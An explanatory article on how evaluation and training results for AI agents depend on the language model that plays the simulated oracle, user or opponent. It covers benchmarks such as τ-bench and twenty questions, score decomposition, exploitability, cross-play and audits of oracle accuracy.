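# Language models as simulated oracles, users and opponents: how far evaluation results depend on the simulator

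## How language models came to play the other side of a test

In the testing and training of AI agents, a simulator is a language model (the type of text-generating system behind chatbots) that plays the other side of an interaction. It may answer the agent's questions, pose as a customer, bargain with the agent, or produce the replies of a computer system. Some abilities appear only in such an exchange. For example, an agent that books flights has to find out what the traveller wants, and an agent that negotiates needs a counterpart. People, or programs with hand-written rules, used to fill this role. Language models now fill it in many tests, so an agent's score may depend partly on which model plays the other side.

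Twenty questions shows the arrangement in its simplest form. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) gave the secret "honey bee" to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. This model was the oracle, a simulator that is given a hidden fact and answers questions about it. The tested agent, the system whose ability the game measures, was the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, specially trained for the game. It was told only that the secret was an animal. It asked whether the animal was a mammal, and the oracle answered no. Further answers established that the animal was cold-blooded, lived mainly on land, was smaller than a house cat and could fly. By the eighth question the agent had ruled out birds and arrived at insects, and with the eleventh it named the honey bee.

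In each round, the agent reads the category and all earlier questions and answers, then writes one question. The oracle, which has the secret in its instructions, replies "Yes", "No" or, if the question names the secret, "Correct". A program adds the question and reply to the record and returns it to the agent. The game stops at "Correct" or after twenty questions, and the agent's score is the share of games it wins. Across 100 animals, the trained agent won 39.2% of its games, compared with 35.0% for the same model before training.

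The untrained model also played the honey bee game, and lost. It first asked whether the animal was domesticated, and the oracle answered no. After learning that the animal ate plants and lived in herds or groups, it spent most of its remaining questions on deer, pigs, goats, camels and other mammals. It played poorly, because it never asked whether the animal was a mammal. But a beekeeper might dispute the oracle's first answer, and a different oracle might have answered yes and led the model to ask different questions. The agent and oracle also came from the same model family, meaning that one developer made both from a shared line of base models with shared training methods, so they had probably learned similar ideas about bees.

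### The four parts

Besides an oracle, a language model can play a user, an opponent or an environment. A user simulator plays a person with a goal, such as a traveller who wants to change a reservation. An opponent's interests conflict wholly or partly with the tested agent's. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023), a set of eight tasks for training language models, includes a car dealership in which the agent sells and the simulator buys. The buyer has a budget, a list of wanted features and one of three temperaments: fond of discounts, fond of features, or impatient.

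A model that plays the environment simulates things rather than a person. Ordinary code usually does this job, as in the LMRL Gym game where the agent walks through a house to put stale food in the fridge. But *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a sandbox that a language model emulates, built to look for risky behaviour in agents.

The roles of oracle, user and opponent overlap. In MediQ, a medical benchmark that Hartmann and colleagues also used, a model plays a patient and the agent plays a doctor who cannot see the patient's record. The patient resembles a user but is in effect an oracle, because its only task is to answer questions from the record.

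In all these cases the simulator has information that the agent has to obtain by talking. The oracle sees the secret. The customer's instructions contain a goal and preferences, and the car buyer's may contain a rule never to buy without a discount. The agent sees only what the simulator writes, so a vague or mistaken reply can make the agent lose the game even when it asked the right question.

The oracle, a program or another language model may decide whether the agent succeeded. In the honey bee game the oracle decided, since its "Correct" ended the game as a win. In Abdulhai and colleagues' version of twenty questions, a program tags the parts of speech in each question and counts a win only if the question ends with the secret and contains no other nouns. In other tests a judge model reads the transcript afterwards and gives a verdict. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026)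 describes this as the way to assess services already in use, where nobody has written down the right outcome beforehand. An oracle that both answers questions and declares the winner can spoil a result by making a mistake in either role. If code declares the winner, the oracle's wrong answers can still spoil the result.

### From human players to simulators

The trained oracle goes back to *GuessWhat?!* (de Vries, Pietquin and colleagues, 2016), a game in which two players saw the same photograph of three to twenty objects. One player, the oracle, was assigned one of the objects at random. The other asked questions, which the oracle could answer with yes, no or not applicable, and then picked an object from a list. Both players were people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. More than 10,000 of them played 155,280 games, of which 84.6% ended with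 the right object.

An ideal questioner halves the remaining candidates with each question. The human players needed more questions than that, but fewer than if they had named the objects one by one. De Vries and colleagues suggest that some players asked extra questions to confirm a guess, which makes sense if the oracle may have made a mistake. The researchers also trained neural networks to play the questioner and the oracle, as baselines for later work.

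By 2022 a single general-purpose model could play both sides of a test. In *Language Model Cascades*, Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022) had LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, play twenty questions against itself. One copy was given the secret and answered questions, while the other tried to guess it. A program masked the secret wherever it appeared in an answer. The model solved 29% of the tasks, but because it played both sides, we can't tell from that figure whether the failures came from bad questions or bad answers.

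LMRL Gym put the arrangement to work for reinforcement learning, a way of training in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Formally, training looks for the policy π (the rule by which the agent picks its next words, given the conversation so far) with the highest expected value of

Σ γᵗ rₜ, summed over the steps t = 0, …, T − 1,

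where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In Abdulhai and colleagues' twenty questions, each question earns −1 until the agent names the secret, so quick wins score highest. The expectation runs over whole conversations, and the simulator writes one side of each.

This kind of training is the main reason researchers stopped using people as the agent's conversation partners. Researchers have to test the agent repeatedly while it learns, and Abdulhai and colleagues judged it infeasible to have people take part in thousands of such conversations. Hartmann and colleagues trained their agents for forty rounds. In each round, the researchers drew 100 secrets, ran a game for each, and had the agent produce eight alternative continuations from the positions in those games.

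Descriptions of LMRL Gym often name GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, as its oracle. That holds only for the first 1,000 games, in which GPT-3.5 also played the guesser. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers then trained two smaller models of the type FLAN-T5-XL on those games, had them play 100,000 more, and kept the small oracle for the final tests. (The main text names another small model, GPT2-medium.)

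The oracle's origin may have affected the results. On eight of the ten task variants, GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt scored below the best agent the researchers had trained. It scored higher on the two guessing games, with 95.7 against 87.1 in twenty questions, where the maximum is 100. Abdulhai and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the oracle had learned from GPT-3.5, which comes from the same developer as GPT-4, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 knows far more about everyday objects than the small GPT-2 models it competed with.

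Current benchmarks routinely use a simulated counterpart. In *T1-Bench* (2026), one model plays a customer with a set goal while another acts as the assistant, and no person takes part during the run. Its designers cite reproducibility, because the data never change and the tools are programs, though the simulated customer may still phrase things differently from one run to the next. Cost is another reason to use simulation. When GPT-4.1 played both sides of τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues paid an average of $0.086 per task for the agent and $0.059 for the customer, and about $40 for one pass through all the tasks.

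The conversations have also grown longer, which gives the simulator more chances to affect the outcome. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) lists 2 to 10 turns for ToolTalk, a benchmark from 2023, and 50 to 100 for VitaBench, from 2025.

### τ-bench and its successors

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched τ-bench in June 2024. Each task is one customer's request to a shop or an airline. The simulated customer receives written instructions on who it is, what it wants and what it would accept. The tested agent receives a policy document with the company's rules and tools for reading and changing a database. In the version that Barres and colleagues describe, the airline database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent has six tools that read it and six that write to it.

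The customer opens with a request. The agent asks questions, consults the database, checks the policy and, if the policy allows, makes the change. After the conversation, code compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. For some tasks, it also checks whether the agent gave the customer required information. Tone doesn't affect the score, so a polite agent that rebooks the wrong flight fails. Because an agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another, researchers report pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all of k separate attempts. The ordinary success rate is pass^1.

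A check of this kind depends on a correct answer key. Princeton's *Benchmark* page on the original airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as faulty, with wrong answer keys, contradictory policies or ambiguous descriptions. Using a judge model instead is not an easy fix. Im ran 2,160 airline and retail conversations and scored them with both a database check and a judge model. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when rerun, but it agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of the conversations. In eleven conversations the agent had made a change that the rules forbade, and the judge passed at least ten of them. A simple rule that compared expected with actual changes caught all eleven. Eleven cases are few, but the two methods disagree often enough overall that their scores should not be ranked together.

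Sierra followed with τ²-bench on 11 June 2025. In its new telecom tasks, the customer has tools too: 15 functions that read the state of a mock phone and 15 that change it. If the customer complains that mobile data does not work, the agent may have to talk the customer through switching off airplane mode, because only the customer can do it. The designers built 2,285 such tasks by combining small faults, and kept 114. Code then checks the state of the phone, such as whether it has service. Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the customer throughout. Annotators found mistakes by this simulated customer in 16% of telecom conversations and 40% or more of those in the older domains.

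One of their experiments removed the customer. The agent got a written summary of the problem and control of the phone, and only had to work out the repair. Success was 18 points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini, another OpenAI model, in the normal conversation than in this setting. Much of the difficulty of the telecom tasks therefore comes from dealing with the customer, whom the simulator plays.

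Different studies use different models to simulate the customer in τ²-bench. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training models with the help of debating teacher models, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its scores and those of Barres and colleagues are both reported as τ²-bench results, but they come from conversations with different simulators.

The current version, τ³-bench, dates from March 2026. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes corrections to the older tasks, a banking domain in which the agent must search 698 company documents, and customers who speak aloud, interrupt and call from noisy places. Harbor's *tau3-bench* page lists 375 tasks in four domains.

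### Three separate questions

An agent's score can change with the manner of the simulated user. In the telecom tasks, Barres and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to play either a patient 41-year-old office administrator or a 64-year-old retired librarian who is confused by technical terms, and agents tended to do better with the administrator. Sierra found that voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks over a clean line with a caller who did not interrupt, and 26–38% under realistic conditions. Neither comparison changed which model played the user.

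Someone choosing between agents may care only about their ranking, which a difficult simulated customer can change if it lowers some agents' scores more than others. If every agent loses ten points, the ranking stays the same, but if one loses ten and its rival two, the ranking can flip. Cao (2026) reports success rates from 64.32% to 83.60% for sixteen systems on the 555 business tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, with the leaders so close together that a small uneven effect would be enough to change the winner.

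A ranking of agents could hold across every simulator and still not hold with people, if all the simulators shared some habit that customers lack, such as patience with a long-winded agent. Abdulhai and colleagues concede that their simulators may behave very differently from people, and offer LMRL Gym as a test of training methods, not of skill in talking to humans. Hartmann and colleagues make a broader claim. They moved their agents from twenty questions to the medical interviews of MediQ, where the smaller agent's accuracy rose slightly, from 46.7% to 47.6%, and they count this as transfer to a new domain. The task was new, but Qwen2.5-72B, which had served as the oracle in training, also played the patient, so the gain might not carry over to another model in that role or to real patients.

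## Why a score belongs to a pair of models: the theory

An agent's score depends on two models, because the simulator writes one side of every conversation. We can write V(agent, simulator) for the agent's expected score on the test's tasks with that simulator. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of competitive Pokémon battles, similarly writes the expected result of a match as V(π₁, π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies. A results table with one number per agent does not show how the score depends on the simulator.

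In reinforcement learning terms, the simulator is part of the environment. An environment's transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. In a conversation, the state is the transcript so far and the action is the agent's reply. The simulated user then adds a response, which produces the next state. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) therefore call the user "the environment's transition function" in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. Two simulator models with the same instructions still write different replies, so replacing one with the other changes the agent's environment, even if the tasks, rules and scoring code stay the same.

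Suh and colleagues add that a model told to role-play a user tends to write predictable replies, which makes the transition function nearly deterministic. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed, so they lead an agent into conversations it may never encounter in simulation.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) classes the simulated user as part of the measuring apparatus, because a model generates the user's turns during the test. Those turns depend on what the agent has just written, unlike a fixed list of exam questions, which is the same for every candidate. A simulator that gives long answers to open questions and short answers to closed ones will help some agents more than others.

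### Splitting a score into four parts

Suppose that two agents, A and B, take the same test with simulator X and again with simulator Y. These scores are invented:

| | Simulator X | Simulator Y | Agent's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Agent B | 72 | 70 | 71 |
| Simulator's mean | 76 | 65 | 70.5 |

Each score is the sum of four terms:

V(i, j) = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here μ is the mean of all the scores. The agent effect αᵢ is agent i's average minus μ, and the simulator effect βⱼ is simulator j's average minus μ. The interaction δᵢⱼ is the pair's score minus the sum of the other three terms. In the table, μ is 70.5, the agent effects are −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B, and the simulator effects are +5.5 for X and −5.5 for Y. For A with X, these terms add up to 75.5, but the score is 80, so the interaction is +4.5. It is also +4.5 for B with Y, and −4.5 for the other two pairs.

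To compare the agents, subtract one score from the other:

V(A, j) − V(B, j) = (α_A − α_B) + (δ_Aj − δ_Bj)

The simulator effect is in both agents' scores, so subtracting B's score from A's cancels it. With X, the agent effects contribute −1 to the difference and the interaction contributes +9, so A leads by 8 points. With Y, the interaction contributes −9, so B leads by 10. Without the interaction, A would score 75.5 and 64.5, B would score 76.5 and 65.5, and B would lead by one point with either simulator. A simulator effect of any size therefore doesn't change the agents' order. An interaction can change the margin, but it reverses the order only if it favours the weaker agent by more than the difference between the agent effects.

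Which terms count as error depends on how someone will use the score. Generalizability theory, a method from educational measurement for tracing variation in scores to its sources, formalizes this. Kishore's (2026) tutorial on language models as raters, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, separates relative error from absolute error. Relative error contains the terms that reorder whatever is being rated, and absolute error also contains the terms that move all scores up or down. A company choosing between A and B needs to consider only relative error. If it has already picked A but will release it only with a score above 75, it needs to consider absolute error, since A passes with X and fails with Y.

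The agent effects also depend on which simulators are in the table. B's one-point lead comes from counting X and Y equally. If we add a third simulator that is nearly a copy of X and gives the same scores, A's average becomes 73.3 and B's 71.3. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem for ordinary benchmarks in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. They split a table of agents and tasks into average skill, average difficulty and a remainder, as above, and wanted a ranking that redundant copies could not change.

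Their solution, Nash averaging, treats the table as a game between two players. One picks an agent and wants a high score, while the other picks a task and wants a low one. The weights are the players' equilibrium strategies, which neither player can improve on by changing strategy alone. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. With simulators in place of tasks, the second player would always pick Y in the invented table, because both agents score lower with it. B would then win by 70 to 60, however many copies of X the table contained.

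The drawback is that X no longer counts at all. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which proposes ranking agents with voting methods instead, describes this weighting as "adversarial task selection". If Y were a badly prompted simulator that resembled no real customer, Nash averaging would still give it all the weight. Even with a weighting rule, someone has to decide which simulators are worth including.

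### What an experiment has to vary

A simple experiment keeps one agent and replaces the simulator. With agent A, the score would drop by 20 points, 11 from the simulator effect and 9 from the interaction. We can't work out that split from A's two scores alone. We also need B's scores, which drop by 11 − 9 = 2 points. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, in which the agent was always GPT-4o and its success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between two of the simulated users. This is good evidence that the score depends on the simulator, but it doesn't show whether another agent's score would have changed by the same amount.

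A claim about rankings needs a crossed design, which tests each of several agents with several simulators. *GAUGE* (2026) ran a grid of 25 agents with one simulator, then reran the whole grid with a simulator from a second provider. *HAS-Bench* (2026) is partly crossed. It varied the simulator but compared the order of its two agents only under a shared one, GPT-4.1, so that order might not hold with another simulator.

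The interaction is a difference between two differences, so it includes the random error in all four scores. In the invented table it is (80 − 60) − (72 − 70) = 18 points. If each score were a success rate over 100 separate conversations, this figure would have a standard error of about 9 points, and even a reversal this large would be only just distinguishable from chance. With 400 conversations per pair, the standard error falls to about 4.5 points.

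More conversations reduce the noise, but they can't remove the interaction itself. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked this out for benchmarks in which a judge model grades the answers, and the same algebra applies to simulators. Let σ²ₐ be the variance of the agent effects, σ²ₐₛ the variance of the interaction, and n the number of simulators. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability of a ranking (the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between agents) approaches

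σ²ₐ / (σ²ₐ + σ²ₐₛ / n)

This formula does not include the number of tasks. If the interaction variance is half the agent variance, a test's reliability cannot exceed 0.67 with one simulator or 0.86 with three.

Anand used 350,000 verdicts to measure these limits for judges. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, the limit for a single judge was 0.60 across all nine judges in the panel and 0.80 across only the six current models. The limit rose to 0.99 when judges compared two answers side by side instead of marking each from 0 to 5. So the size of the interaction depends heavily on how the test works. Anand's figures should not be applied to simulators, because a simulator helps to produce the conversation, whereas a judge reads a finished answer.

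Repeating the test with one simulator makes the result look more reliable than it is, because the interaction is the same each time. Kishore illustrates this with artificial data in which three models rate 120 short texts under four wordings of the instructions, five times each. Repeated ratings by the same model with the same wording agreed very well (0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect). But the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 when other models and wordings counted as equally acceptable. Five repetitions raised it to 0.78, while one rating from each of three models raised it to 0.87. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives the general rule that averaging within one design reduces random variation, but only averaging across designs reduces the contribution of a fixed choice, such as the model.

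Researchers also have to state which simulators their results are meant to cover. If they treat three simulators as a sample from all competent ones, the interaction is a source of error. If they care only about those three, the interaction is part of what they are measuring, and the reliability rises, from 0.93 to 0.98 with the same ratings in Kishore's example. The higher figure is legitimate, but it supports a claim only about those three simulators.

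### Training as a best response

So far the agents have been fixed, but training changes an agent to suit its simulator, which tends to enlarge the interaction. When the simulator's behaviour is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent environment. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest expected score in that environment, which game theorists call a best response. The training objective is V(agent, X), which doesn't include scores with any other partner.

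Suppose a simulated customer always gives its booking number in the first message. An agent that never asks for the number loses nothing in training, and may even gain by finishing sooner. The agent has learned the right behaviour for its training environment, but it will fail with a customer who forgets to mention the number.

In rock-paper-scissors, even a small habit in the training partner can determine what the agent learns. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the partner plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Always playing paper earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points per game, more than any other policy. So the agent learns to always play paper, and it loses every game to an opponent who always plays scissors.

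Exploitability measures this weakness. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Every such two-player game has a value v*, the expected score that a perfect player can guarantee. The shortfall of a policy π is

v* − V(π, b(π))

where b(π) is the opponent's best response to π. Exploitability is the average of this shortfall over the two seats at the table. In rock-paper-scissors v* is 0. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, and choosing at random with equal odds has an exploitability of 0. The random player is safe against everybody, but it also earns nothing from the partner who favours rock. An agent that scores best in training and an agent that is hardest to beat can thus be quite different agents.

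Rock-paper-scissors is also the standard example of non-transitive play, because paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but paper loses to scissors. The Elo system used in chess can't represent this, because it gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that rock, paper and scissors all get the same Elo rating, so the predicted result is an even match for every pair. They show that any table of results, converted to log-odds, splits into a transitive part, which is a difference between ratings, and a cyclic part that ratings miss. In the terms used above, the ratings are the agent and opponent effects, and the cyclic part is the interaction.

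Cycles also occur among strong Go programs. One version of DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second beat the older program Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to a larger set of results, including these, predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. When agents form a cycle like this, which one is best depends on the opponents.

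### Self-play, cross-play and the worst case

In self-play, an agent trains or plays with copies of itself. This works well for games like chess, where an agent that reaches equilibrium can expect to do no worse against an unfamiliar opponent than against its copy. In cooperative games it can fail badly, because the copies may settle on conventions that no other partner knows. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied how to train agents that can cooperate with a new partner without practising together first.

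In Hu and colleagues' simplest example, two players each choose one of ten levers without talking, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained in self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with its copy. Another agent, trained separately, is likely to settle on a different lever, so the two agents would average about 0.11 together. The sensible choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, finds it by shuffling the labels of equivalent actions during training, so that the agent can't rely on an arbitrary choice among them.

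Cross-play is the test that exposes the problem. Researchers train several agents separately, pair each with all the others and put the scores in a square table. In the notation of Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, simplified here by ignoring who moves first,

SP = average of V(πᵢ, πᵢ)

XP = average of V(πᵢ, πⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j

The self-play score (SP) is the mean of the table's diagonal, and the cross-play score (XP) is the mean of all the other entries. A large gap between them means that the agents depend on conventions they formed in training. Hu and colleagues found such a gap in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and pass hints. Out of a maximum of 25 points, agents from one leading method scored 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Other-play raised the cross-play score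 to 15.32 and hardly changed the self-play score.

The size of the gap depends on how much the task makes the agent and its partner rely on each other. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that agents in one simple game lost 34.2% of their reward when paired with a partner trained separately under identical conditions. They lost nothing noticeable in two other games, which needed no coordination.

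Many tests with language models lie on or near the diagonal. When LaMDA played both sides of twenty questions, or GPT-4.1 played both agent and customer in τ²-bench, the model had a partner that phrased and interpreted things as it did. The matched setting, in which an agent is tested with the simulator it trained against, is also on the diagonal, even if the two are different models.

A cross-play test is more demanding when the partners differ more. Most published tests vary only the random seed, the number that starts off each training run. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this is too lenient by training agents with eleven variants of the other-play code, eight seeds each, on the card game Yokai. Partners from the same variant averaged 4.89 points, practically the same as the 4.85 averaged by partners from different variants. But all the agents came from one training method in one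 game. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes cross-play within one training method from cross-play between methods, and uses both.

Hu and colleagues called cross-play a "cheap proxy" for play with people, but their small study shows its limits. They had 20 members of a board game club play Hanabi with two bots. The bot trained by other-play averaged 15.75 points with them, and an earlier self-play bot averaged 9.15. Yet the self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in the seed. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats high cross-play between seeds as necessary but not sufficient for cooperating with strangers. Its agents are language models that write a game-playing program. When told to maximise the self-play score, the more capable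 models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play, so greater ability doesn't by itself prevent overfitting to a partner.

Worst-case evaluation replaces the average partner with the most damaging one. Researchers cannot compute this best response exactly in a large game, so they freeze the tested agent and train a new one, the exploiter, to beat it. *NashPG* (2025), for instance, reports results against a newly trained exploiter alongside results from ordinary matches. The exploiter may miss a weakness, so its success is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

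Results from ordinary matches can hide how exploitable an agent is. In Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, Timbers and colleagues found that a standard reinforcement learning agent lost to a near-optimal player by only 0.72 points per game. A best response, meaning the strategy that wins the most against a given player, would have won about 2.4 points per game from the agent, slightly more than a best response would win from a player who acts at random. Angliss and colleagues trained an exploiter against each of their four top-rated Pokémon agents, and all four exploiters ended up winning about 100% of their games.

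Exploitability does not distinguish a strong chess player with one flaw that a clever opponent can always use from a player who resigns on the first move. Both are maximally exploitable, so Timbers and colleagues suggest also looking at how much training the exploiter needs. Exploitability works well for negotiation and other contests but poorly for customer service, because the worst possible customer refuses to say what is wrong, and every agent fails equally with that customer.

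### What a held-out simulator can establish

Researchers can check whether an agent's gains depend on its training partner by testing it with a held-out simulator, one never used for training. This test needs a baseline. Suppose that B in the invented table is an untrained agent and A is the same agent after training against X. A's fall from 80 with X to 60 with Y proves little by itself, because Y might simply be harder. Comparing A with B shows that training added 8 points with X and took away 10 with Y. Suh and colleagues likewise compare assistants only when they face the same simulator.

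If a gain disappears with the held-out simulator, it was at least partly specific to the training partner. This inference holds only if good agents can do well with the held-out simulator. An oracle that answered at random would eliminate any agent's gains, even if the agent had learned to ask better questions.

If the gain persists with a held-out simulator, the agent has learned more than quirks unique to the training simulator, but it may have learned quirks that the two simulators share. Two models from one developer are more likely to share quirks, and Anand's judges disagreed about twice as much across model families as within them. A held-out simulator from another family is therefore a stricter test, though it is still one case, and a second might give a different result. In a study by Chirra and colleagues, two Hanabi players scored almost the same, 19.7 and 19.3, with bots trained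 on human games, but 5.2 and 14.9 with a different bot that follows conventions human players use. Neither player had trained with any of these bots. Chirra and colleagues conclude that diverse, held-out partners are not necessarily representative of the real world.

Generalizing from simulators to people requires separate evidence. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into all three artificial raters, and every measure of their consistency counted it as genuine signal. Only a comparison with human ratings revealed it. A crossed design would likewise miss a habit common to all simulators. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) agrees with the theory that an agent's success with a simulator shows only that it can handle that simulator. In Suh and colleagues' study, an assistant that had improved against a role-playing simulator won only 51% of comparisons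 with its untrained version when people chose between them.

A held-out simulator also doesn't reliably measure the worst case, since it was not designed to find the agent's weaknesses. It stays held out only as long as nobody acts on its scores. If researchers train twenty versions of an agent and publish the one that does best with Y, they have selected for how Y behaves, and they need a new simulator to measure how much of the gain is real.

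## Audits of the simulator's answers against a known truth

Comparing two simulators shows whether they lead to different scores, but not which of them is right. Where a correct answer exists, researchers can check a simulator's replies against it. People can work out what an oracle should have answered, and researchers can run the real code of a simulated software tool and compare the results. This checks only the content of the replies, so a simulator could pass and still behave unlike a person.

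### An oracle checked by hand

In *AFFORDANCE 20Q*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited the oracle in a variant of twenty questions. The agent sees a list of eight abilities, such as storing liquid, floating on water or piercing something, and has to pick the one that the hidden object has, rather than name the object. It may ask only about material, shape, size and surface. The oracle, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, reads a description of the object's physical properties and answers yes or no. The same model also checks the questions and rejects forbidden ones, such as what the object is for. The benchmark has 1,009 games with 454 objects. People won 64.2% of a sample of the games, and the best of fifteen models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, won 45.9% of the full set.

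For the audit, three people labelled the correct answers to 300 questions from the games. Qwen3-8B agreed with their labels on 85.2% of the questions, Qwen3-14B on 93.4% and GPT-5 on 95.5%. The gap between the two Qwen models is too large to be chance, but the gap between Qwen3-14B and GPT-5 is only about six questions and could be.

Qwen3-14B agreed with the human labels on 98.0% of questions about material and 95.7% of those about shape, but only 88.2% of those about surface and 84.8% of those about size. Most of the size errors were on questions that compared the object with something else, such as whether it was larger than a shoebox. The description doesn't state the answer to these questions, so the oracle has to estimate it.

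Jiang and colleagues then made GPT-5 the oracle and had six agents replay all 1,009 games. Each agent played once without help and once with added rules, which a language model had drafted from databases of common-sense facts and which list the physical properties that make an action possible. The success rates in percent, and the changes in points when GPT-5 took over as the oracle, were:

| Agent | No rules, Qwen3-14B oracle | No rules, GPT-5 oracle | Change without rules | Rules, Qwen3-14B oracle | Rules, GPT-5 oracle | Change with rules |
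|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5 | 37.9 | +2.4 | 32.4 | 34.8 | +2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 22.8 | 24.4 | +1.6 | 31.2 | 31.8 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.3 | 24.7 | −2.6 | 32.9 | 34.5 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.1 | 23.3 | −1.8 | 33.2 | 32.6 | −0.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 34.9 | 35.2 | +0.3 | 35.5 | 33.7 | −1.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27.4 | 27.9 | +0.5 | 33.7 | 34.7 | +1.0 |

According to the paper, changing the oracle shifts scores by at most 2.6 points, leaves the ranking the same, and doesn't affect which agents the rules help or hurt. The first claim is correct, but the table contradicts the other two. Without the rules, Qwen3.5-9B leads GPT-5-mini by 2.3 points under the Qwen oracle and trails it by 1.1 under the GPT-5 oracle. With the rules, changing the oracle moves GPT-5 from fifth place to first and MiniMax-M2.5 from first to fourth. The rules raise MiniMax's score by 0.6 points under the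 Qwen oracle and lower it by 1.5 under the GPT-5 oracle.

These reversals may be noise. For success rates near 25%, the difference between two separate sets of 1,009 games has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so chance could easily produce even the largest shift, 2.6 points. The agents played the same games under both oracles, which should make the comparison more precise. The gain in precision depends on how many games changed from a win to a loss or back, but the paper gives only the totals.

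In the columns without rules, the two Qwen agents lost 2.2 points on average under the GPT-5 oracle, and the two GPT agents gained 2.0. The six shifts average almost zero, so the new oracle made the game neither easier nor harder overall, and any real effect would depend on the pairing of agent and oracle. The 4.2-point difference between the two families is about twice its standard error if we treat the games as separate, but it is one of many patterns a reader could pick out of this table after the fact. With the rules, the difference shrinks to 1.0 point, and one of the Qwen agents gains. These results are therefore only weak evidence that agents do better with an oracle from their own family.

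The swap also compared two good oracles that read the same descriptions. It doesn't show what the results would have been with Qwen3-8B, which gave more than twice as many wrong answers as Qwen3-14B in the audit.

The checker affected some scores far more than the choice of oracle did. If it rejects three questions in a row, the game ends and counts as a loss. This happened in 36.4% of GPT-5-mini's games and 26.4% of Qwen3.5-9B's, but in fewer than 4% of most agents' games. Leaving out the terminated games raises GPT-5-mini's score from 22.8% to 35.8%, and its rank among the fifteen models from twelfth to seventh. Jiang and colleagues write that the overall ranking doesn't change in this case either. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B are also the two agents that traded places under the new oracle. The human labels cover only the oracle's answers, so we can't tell how many of the checker's rejections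 were justified.

### What a few wrong answers cost

An oracle that is right 95% of the time sounds reliable. But if its errors are independent of each other, the chance that all twenty answers in a game are right is only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

With the 93.4% measured for Qwen3-14B the chance is 26%, and with Qwen3-8B's 85.2% it is 4%.

One wrong answer doesn't have to lose the game, because the agent can cross-check. Information theory gives the cost more precisely. A correct answer to a yes/no question carries at most 1 bit, enough to halve the number of candidates. If each answer is wrong with probability p, it carries at most

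1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.05, H(p) is about 0.29, which leaves 0.71 bits per answer. Twenty answers with a 5% error rate therefore provide at most 14.3 bits, enough to single out one object among about 20,000, while twenty perfect answers could single out one among about a million. Jiang and colleagues' agents need only 3 bits because they choose among eight abilities, so in principle they have many questions to spare for checking.

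Random errors are the easier kind to deal with. An agent that asks the same question three times and takes the majority answer cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.7%. Random errors also affect all agents at about the same rate, so over many games they lower the scores more than they change the agents' ranking.

Repeating a question doesn't remove systematic errors. In the honey bee game, the oracle answered that the animal was not domesticated, and it would probably have given the same answer if the agent had asked again. Jiang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to make the models' output as repeatable as possible, so a wrong answer is likely to stay wrong in every rerun.

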